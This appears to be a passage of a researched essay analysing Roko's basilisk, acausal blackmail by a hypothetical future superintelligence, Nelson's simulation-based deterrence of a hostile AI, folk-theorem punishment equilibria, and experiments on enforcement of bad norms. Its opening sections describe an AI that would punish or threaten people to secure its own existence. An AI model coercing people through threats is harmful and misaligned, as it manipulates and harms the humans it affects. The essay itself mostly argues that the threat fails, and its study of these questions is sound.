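In Roko's argument, the AI is the punisher and people are the potential offenders. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* quotes his July 2010 post, in which he suggested that a benevolent superintelligence might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about threats to humanity's survival but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would give more, which would make such an AI more likely to exist. Roko thought the AI would particularly target people who had considered the argument, because they were better able to foresee the punishment.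 The argument is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing the argument was supposed to put people in danger.

*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* explains that Roko was arguing against ever building this sort of AI, although many later accounts describe his argument as an appeal for donations to AI research. He was criticizing Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should pursue *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Other LessWrong users rejected Roko's argument both as a reason to oppose AI safety work and as a reason to support it.

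Yudkowsky responded angrily, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. The ban drew far more attention to the argument and led outsiders to assume that LessWrong users believed it. In 2014, he wrote that he had never thought Roko was right, and that he had deleted the post because some variant of the argument might harm people who thought about it and because reading the post could do nobody any good. (Roko had mentioned someone who had nightmares about the idea.) Yudkowsky has said that, as far as he knows, the argument does not work.

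LessWrong explains the reasoning with two agents, Alice and Bob, who will exist only after her. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Alice knows Bob's exact code and is certain that he will exist, so the threat can influence her before he exists. If Bob were a causal decision theorist, she would see in his code that he wouldn't bother to punish her. The argument therefore requires a punisher that doesn't follow causal decision theory and a potential offender that knows this.

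### What would the AI gain by punishing people?

Many commenters objected that the AI would be wasting resources, since punishing people can't make it have existed sooner. But if the AI is updateless, a policy of punishing is worthwhile when *p* > *c*/(*h* + *c*), the threshold given earlier. Here *h* is what the AI loses when someone doesn't help, *c* is what it loses by punishing that person, and *p* is the share of people who help because of the policy. If *c* is a millionth of *h*, the policy is worthwhile even if only one person in a million responds.

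*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, which defends a version where the AI isn't benevolent, suggests that the AI could use even fewer resources by punishing people only in a few randomly selected universes. So the waste of resources isn't enough to refute the argument. The objection is stronger against Roko's original version, because an AI with humane values would also count the victims' suffering as a reason not to punish. Yudkowsky denied that an AI that tortured people could be called friendly.

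His main objection concerns *p*. The AI would prefer that people believe in the punishment and that it never has to carry it out. It has a reason to follow through only if people could tell whether it would, and he thought that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to be in Alice's position even if they tried. If so, *p* is zero, and punishing people is a waste, however few resources it takes.

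In one online exchange, a defender of the argument thought that a rough prediction might be enough. People can't foresee a chess program's moves, but they know that it will normally give up a pawn rather than its queen. The reply was that people understand chess and have seen many games, but have no comparable knowledge or experience for predicting how a superintelligence would make acausal decisions.

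*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* points out that the basilisk argument deeply disturbs many people, and treats this as evidence that the threat works. But these people are reacting to the argument, not to any AI's actual policy. Like the mastermind's fear of the robot policeman with an unloaded gun, their fear gives the punisher no reason to follow through.

### Can people simply refuse?

In 2010, Yudkowsky said there was an obvious equilibrium in which people accept mutually beneficial acausal trades and ignore acausal blackmail. LessWrong also recommends a firm policy of refusing blackmail, but notes that nobody has formally defined a blackmail-free equilibrium or proved which decision theories would give in to blackmail.

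Yudkowsky has said that if he and another person were dividing $10, and he thought $5 each was fair but the other person demanded $6, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so demanding more than $5 would gain them nothing. Yudkowsky did not apply this rule to Roko's AI, but if people owe it nothing, then by the same reasoning they should never give in to its demands.

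*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* raises a concern about people who heard of this defence too late to commit themselves to it. These people can still refuse after they have understood the threat, and the AI needs to predict what they will do then. Refusing could harm them only if the AI punishes anyway, and it has a reason to punish only if enough other people would give in.

### Do rival punishers cancel out?

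Another objection is that a different AI might punish people for helping Roko's. Let *a* be the probability of being punished for not helping, *b* the probability of being punished for helping, *S* the harm the punishment does and *e* the cost of helping. In this invented model, someone who took both threats at face value would help if (*a* − *b*)*S* > *e*.

The threats cancel completely if *a* equals *b*, but even a small difference may make helping worthwhile. If the punishment is a million times as bad as the cost of helping, *a* only has to exceed *b* by slightly more than one in a million. Anyone who reasons this way can be manipulated by whoever describes the worst punishment, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* replies that the basilisk is far more plausible than a stranger's arbitrary threat, because people may build a superintelligence.

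Defenders also give two reasons to think *a* is larger than *b*. More people have heard of Roko's AI than of its rivals, and AIs with different goals might all benefit if people felt pressure to create one of them. Critics reply that helping one AI makes others less likely to exist, and that people who give in to one threat invite more. Yudkowsky suggested that a friendly AI could cancel the effects of any real blackmail, which would remove the motive for it.

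Nobody has a good way to estimate *a* or *b*, so cancellation is a weak objection by itself, but it is stronger when combined with the problem of prediction. An argument's fame can make an AI more likely to punish only if the AI's actual policy affects what people do. If the policy has no such effect, the only AIs left to fear are those that would punish people for some other reason, and nobody knows what those AIs would want.

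Nelson's proposal also has rivals, since a hostile AI that had won could run copies of itself and reward those that attacked. If the friendly future has a probability of one half and contains one copy, nine such copies in the future where the hostile AI won would reduce *q* from 50% to about 9%. Matolcsi thinks that few other simulators are as likely as a successful humanity, but Nelson accepted that other simulation arguments might completely overwhelm his.

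### How many punishers does each proposal need?

Nelson's proposal needs only one successful civilization, or even a few people in it with enough resources. A given AI has a threshold for *q*, and one punisher can reach it alone by running more copies, whereas the invented case required 60 separate agents to punish. Copies that other people run also count towards the same threshold.

Roko also imagined a single, all-powerful AI. One AI would be enough to deter people if they could read its policy as Alice reads Bob's. Since they can't, they could respond at most to what they expect from future AIs in general. The threat would then work only if a large share of the AIs that might exist would punish people for the same thing. Each AI would have a reason to punish only if its decision was correlated with the others', as with other punishers that potential offenders can judge only as a group.

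Prediction is much less of a problem for Nelson's proposal, because the potential offender is a superintelligence that can read the promise and study the people who made it. But it may predict that they won't keep their promise. Even if they would, the proposal fails against an AI that gives too little weight to the possibility that it is a copy, or that has no use for anything they can offer. Roko's argument fails because people can't predict the AI well enough to give it a reason to punish them, and they have no reason to try.

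## When does a practice of punishment leave everyone worse off?

Nelson and Roko were concerned with whether a threat would change what someone did. A threat can succeed at that and still do harm, if the rule it enforces is a bad one. In a dialogue that appeared on LessWrong in 2023, a character called Rowan proposes that if people manage to build a superintelligent AI that shares their aims, they should punish anyone whose "cosmic crimes" made that outcome less likely. (Roko's AI would punish people merely for not helping enough.)

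Rowan compares this to tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. Neal, the other character, answers that a tit-for-tat player only withholds a favour, which a self-interested player would do in that round anyway. A punisher goes out of its way to make someone worse off, and Neal thinks agents who do this to each other can get stuck in a situation they all hate.

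### A hundred dials

Neal's example has 100 prisoners, each with a dial that goes from 30 to 100. In every ten-second round, the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of all the dials. The heat is agonizing but never kills anyone, and every prisoner wants the place to be as cool as possible. In a single round, each would choose 30 whatever the others did. But they all keep their dials at 99, because they follow this rule:

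1. Set your dial to the target, which starts at 99.
2. If anyone sets a dial below the target, the target for the next round is 100.
3. Otherwise, the target for the next round is 99.

A prisoner who turns their dial down to 30 lowers the temperature from 99 to 98.31, a gain of 0.69 degrees. In the next round everyone chooses 100, which is 1 degree hotter than usual, so the prisoner loses 0.31 overall. Staying at 30 for good doesn't help either, because the other 99 dials stay at 100 and the temperature is 99.3 from then on.

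A temperature of 99.3 is each prisoner's minimax, the worst that the others can force on it. By the folk theorem for repeated games (Xu 2025, *ECON 6110, Microeconomic Theory III Section 8*), sufficiently patient players can enforce any feasible payoffs that are individually rational. Here that covers every temperature from 30 to about 99.3.

### Does the option to punish add only bad equilibria?

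Rowan comes to suspect that a punishment option lowers the payoff every player can guarantee itself, and so allows more bad equilibria but no more good ones. The Prisoner's Dilemma with Hofstadter's payoffs illustrates this. Players who repeat the game indefinitely can already sustain cooperation, worth 3 each per round, by threatening to defect, which would leave each with 1. Suppose each player can also give up 1 to reduce the other's payoff by 4 (these numbers are invented). The payoff each can guarantee itself then falls from 1 to −3. Equilibria in which both players average −2 become possible, whereas mutual cooperation was already possible without the punishment option.

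This argument holds only if the players already have something to withhold. In the invented game of offence and punishment, the victim has nothing to withhold, so without the option to punish, the potential offender offends and is sure of getting 2. The option reduces what the offender can guarantee itself from 2 to 0, so compliance becomes an equilibrium. A lower guarantee gives the players more ways to control each other, which can leave them better or worse off. *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, a restatement of the dialogue, similarly calls the folk theorems neutral. They guarantee an equilibrium at 31 degrees as well as one at 99, and don't predict which will occur.

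Neal's distinction is still useful where agents do exchange favours. An agent that stops doing favours for an offender saves itself effort, so its threat to stop is easy to believe. Stopping also can't leave the offender worse off than it would have been on its own.

### Would the prisoners stay at 99?

One critic of the dialogue objected that the 99-degree equilibrium isn't subgame perfect, because nobody would want to carry out the punishment. That is true of the version in *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, where everyone responds to a deviation by choosing 100 forever. The others will then choose 100 whatever any one prisoner does, so that prisoner would do better to choose 30 and be 0.7 degrees cooler.

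Under the rule above, however, a prisoner who refuses to punish causes another round at 100. Refusing gains 0.7 now and loses 1 next round, so punishing is the best reply for anyone who cares about the next round at least 70% as much as the present one. The critic withdrew the objection after another reader pointed this out. Stricter standards don't generally eliminate bad equilibria either. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) requires strategies to remain subgame perfect for all sufficiently patient players, and finds that a large set of payoffs survives, though smaller than in the usual folk theorem.

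A better objection is that one stubborn prisoner can break the equilibrium. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable* describes a prisoner who always chooses 30, whatever the others do. The target then stays at 100, so the others face no further punishment and can each lower the temperature by choosing 30 too. A more robust rule starts with a lower target and adds one degree for each prisoner who deviates. If the target starts at 79, for example, 20 stubborn prisoners raise it only to 99, and the others still lose by joining them. This equilibrium is harder to break, but the prisoners suffer less while it lasts.

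In the original version, two prisoners can also escape by acting together. If both choose 30 and the other 98 punish them by choosing 100, the temperature is 98.6, which is better than 99. A Nash equilibrium doesn't have to withstand joint changes like this.

It is also unclear how the prisoners would have adopted such a rule. A reader of *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* simulated learning agents that chose between always playing 30, always playing 100, playing at random and following the 99-degree rule. Each agent occasionally switched strategies, favouring those that had done well. In all ten runs, everyone ended up at 30 within 10,000 steps. But the agents started with random strategies, so the runs don't show whether a population already at 99 would move away from it. Another reader suggested that people might have adopted the rule when the place was freezing and 99 was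 helpful, and then kept punishing deviations after conditions changed. Taboos could outlast their purpose in this way, especially if people punish anyone who questions them.

The folk theorem for program games implies that agents who never meet could face a similar trap in a single round. In a hypothetical example, each of 100 agents runs a program that chooses 99 if all the other programs are identical to it and 100 otherwise. If one agent alone switches to 30, the other programs choose 100, and that agent gets 99.3. It can't set an example for the other agents, because they never see what it does.

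The agents may think alike, though. If *k* agents switch to 30 together and the rest choose 100, the temperature is 100 − 0.7*k*, which is below 99 once *k* is at least 2. An evidential decision theorist therefore has reason to switch if it expects at least one other agent to switch when it does. Isolated agents would also struggle to settle on 99 in the first place, because nothing distinguishes it from the other bad temperatures, while 30 is the obvious choice for anyone who wants to be cool.

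### Punishing people who don't punish

The writer Scott Alexander imagined a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and where all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, including this one. Each citizen could hate the shocks and still enforce them for fear of the others. One reader of the dialogue thought this example showed more clearly than the dials that the scenario starts from a contrived equilibrium. Another pointed out that the prisoners' rule would be harder to break if each prisoner could hurt a particular person a lot by accepting a small loss, and if the prisoners also punished anyone who failed to punish, and anyone who let that failure pass.

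Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, explain how such enforcement could last without an endless series of penalties. In their model, people mostly copy whoever is doing well, but also tend slightly to copy the majority. Once nearly everyone cooperates, only occasional slips need punishing, so a person who cooperates but never punishes saves very little. A weak tendency to conform is then enough to keep people punishing. The weight on conformity has to exceed roughly

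*e* × (cost of punishing ÷ loss to the person punished),

where *e* is the rate of slips. If people slip 1% of the time and punishing costs a third of what it inflicts, the required weight is about 0.3%. To sustain cooperation without any punishment, it would have to be above 50%, which Henrich and Boyd consider implausible because no new practice could ever spread.

If that isn't enough, people can also punish those who failed to punish. They need to do this only when one person mistakenly fails to cooperate and another then fails to punish them, so they lose even less by doing it. At some level of punishment, the loss is so small that conformity outweighs it. Punishment at that level then makes it worthwhile to punish at the level below, and so on down to cooperation itself.

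Punishment can sustain a norm even if the norm is useless. In Henrich and Boyd's equations, cooperators and defectors share the benefits of cooperation equally, so those benefits don't affect which of the two does better. People comply if they expect to lose more from punishment than from complying, whether or not the practice helps anyone. Henrich and Boyd use competition between groups to explain how cooperation spreads once it is stable in one group. Agents who never meet can't copy more successful groups, so they would need some other way to avoid settling on a bad norm.

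Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, tested whether people would enforce a harmful norm. Groups of four played 20 rounds. In each round, players could put up to 20 units into a shared fund, which returned 0.8 units to the group for every unit they put in. In half the groups, players could then pay 1 unit to take 3 from another player.

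Players contributed an average of 3.4 units per round when they could punish one another and 0.7 when they could not. Over the whole experiment, the extra contributions lowered each player's earnings by 10.8 units, before counting the cost of the punishments. Players mainly punished people who had contributed less than the rest. They could not have been taking revenge on whoever had punished them, because the experimenters hid who had punished whom and reshuffled the players' labels every round.

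Abbink and colleagues then showed the instructions to new participants and paid them for guessing which contributions most people would consider appropriate. More than half said that contributing nothing was very inappropriate, even though it was best for the group. Among participants who saw records of earlier games with punishment, those whose records showed more punishment tended to condemn zero contributions more strongly.

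This is good evidence that people will sometimes punish behaviour that benefits their group, but it doesn't show that they will enforce any rule. Contributing still helped the other three players at the contributor's expense, so it looked like generosity, and people may have brought a norm from situations where generosity benefits the group. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* also suggests a limit, because it finds that participants in economic games mostly punish defectors and direct only a small proportion of punishment at people who cooperate. A harmful norm that resembles a helpful one may therefore be a more realistic danger than a norm like 99 degrees.

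### When is a threat extortion?

If punishment can enforce bad rules, potential offenders need to know which threats should influence them. One possible test is whether the threatener is better off because the other party exists. In the invented game, the punisher gets 0 if the potential offender holds back and would also have got 0 if there had been no potential offender, so successful deterrence leaves it no better off than if the other party didn't exist. By contrast, an extorter who demands 3 and threatens to inflict a loss of 5 gets 3 if the target pays, but would have got nothing without a target.

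A related test is to suppose that the other party never responds to threats. An extorter that knows this has no reason to approach the target, and gets 0. The punisher still suffers the offence and gets −4, because ignoring threats doesn't remove the offender's motive.

Other tests are whether the threatened person is breaking an agreed standard of conduct and whether carrying out the threat would repair any harm. The tests can give different answers, as the table shows.

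| Threat | Does the threatener gain from the other's existence? | Would the other be breaking an agreed standard? | Would carrying it out repair the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer will burn his neighbour's barn unless the neighbour returns the help he promised | Yes | Yes | No |
| A shop will wreck a rival that attracts its customers with better service | No | No | No |
| A car owner will make a rocket company pay for a car that its rocket crushed | No | Yes | Yes |

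The farmer's threat is extortion under the existence test, because he is better off having a neighbour to trade help with. By the standard of keeping promises, he is enforcing an agreement, even if burning the barn is excessive. The existence test would allow the shop's threat, because the shop would be better off if its rival had never existed, although most people accept that businesses may compete. It would also allow someone to threaten a stranger over an ugly haircut, for the same reason.

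An agreed standard therefore gives more sensible answers, but only where one exists. In the comments on *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory*, one critic argued that people don't agree on what is fair and that most acts are good for some people and bad for others. The reply was that voting, laws and negotiation give people workable standards in particular areas. Agents who never meet have none of these and would have to derive the same standard separately. They could apply the existence test more easily, because it needs only the payoffs, but a potential offender that relied on it would heed the shop and ignore the farmer.

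Rowan's proposal passes the existence test, because the people imposing the punishment would have been safer without the offenders. But it may fail the test of an agreed standard. If nobody had settled which risks were acceptable when the offenders took them, the offenders could not have predicted what the punishers would later call a crime.

When two parties disagree about what is fair, refusing unfair demands only some of the time does less damage than always refusing them. Suppose two people are dividing $100 and each believes their own fair share is $60. If both refuse anything less, they get nothing. Under Yudkowsky's proposed rule for unfair demands, a person faced with the other's demand for $60 accepts it with a probability slightly below two-thirds. On average, the person making the demand then gets slightly less than $40 and the person responding gets about $26.67.

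### Could offenders repair the harm instead?

*Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* adopts a principle from Yudkowsky that agents should look for ways to hurt someone only to avoid hurting them. After an offence, they should look for ways to repair the damage and prevent another offence. The law already has tools for this, namely *restitution* when one person gains at another's expense and *damages* when one person causes another a loss.

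If the offender in the invented game had to pay the victim damages of 4, offending would be worth −2, and the offender would hold back. The victim would end up with 0 after an offence instead of −5. Even if collecting the money cost 1, the victim would get −1, which is better than the −4 it gets by doing nothing. The victim would therefore want to collect damages after an offence, which makes the threat to do so subgame perfect.

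Damages can also allow acts that are worthwhile overall. Suppose someone could gain $100,000 by causing another person to lose $20,000 and had no chance to negotiate first. *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* suggests asking what the other person would have agreed to. They might have wanted their $20,000 back plus half of the remaining $80,000. With that payment of $60,000, both end up $40,000 better off. Punishment severe enough to deter the act would have prevented both gains.

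Critics in the comments pointed out that some losses are irreparable, and that thieves who are seldom caught may not have enough money to pay for all the harm they do. In the invented game, if victims can identify only one offender in four, damages of 4 cost an offender 1 on average, so offending still brings a net gain of 1. To deter the offence, the payment would have to be above 8, which is more than twice the harm and therefore partly a punishment. One participant read the principle as a way of searching for responses, with harm to the offender considered only if nothing else will prevent a repeat offence.

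If no signal can pass between two agents, the victim can't collect compensation from the offender. The offender could still make amends by acting in its own part of the world in a way the victim values, but it would do so only out of goodwill or because of a further threat against those who refuse.

### What if the punisher makes mistakes?

So far, punishers have correctly identified offenders. Suppose instead that the punisher in the invented game punishes a guilty agent with probability *g* and an innocent one with probability ε. Holding back is then worth −5ε to a potential offender, and offending is worth 2 − 5*g*. Deterrence works if *g* − ε is above 0.4. An agent that is almost as likely to be punished when innocent as when guilty has little reason to hold back, however harsh the penalty is.

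Mistakes can make punishment harmful even when they are far too rare to stop it from deterring. For example, a population of 10,000 agents might include a few who would offend if nobody punished them. Suppose a policy of punishment deters all of them, but the punisher also mistakes 1% of the 10,000 for offenders. The table shows everyone's gains and losses compared with no punishment.

| Agents who would otherwise offend | Punisher | Gains that deterred agents give up | Losses from mistaken punishment | Total |
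|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −60 | −20 | −500 | −580 |
| 100 | 300 | −200 | −500 | −400 |
| 500 | 1,900 | −1,000 | −500 | 400 |

With only ten would-be offenders, everyone is worse off on average. The punisher saves 40 by preventing offences but loses 100 by punishing innocent agents, and all the others face a new risk of punishment. In general, everyone is worse off on average when the share of would-be offenders is below a quarter of the error rate. The total payoff improves only when their share is more than three times the error rate. Between these levels, the policy does more harm than good overall but still benefits the punisher, so a self-interested punisher would keep it even though an impartial one would not.

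These figures assume that the punisher waits to see whether an agent offends. A punisher that must rely on prediction will probably make more mistakes. At an error rate of 10%, the total improves only if more than 30% of agents would otherwise offend. An isolated punisher would also never hear from the innocent agents it had harmed.

Mistakes do the most damage when punishment never ends. Suppose two players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma follow the grim trigger policy, and each defects by accident in 1% of rounds. On average, one of them will slip after about 50 rounds, and both will then defect forever, although both wanted to cooperate. A policy that punishes for a limited time and then forgives loses only a few rounds to each accident. Similarly, a punisher who might be wrong has reason to choose the mildest penalty that still deters. In the invented game with an error rate of 1% and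 certain punishment of the guilty, reducing the offender's loss from 5 to 2.1 would still make offending unprofitable and cut the harm to innocent agents by more than half.
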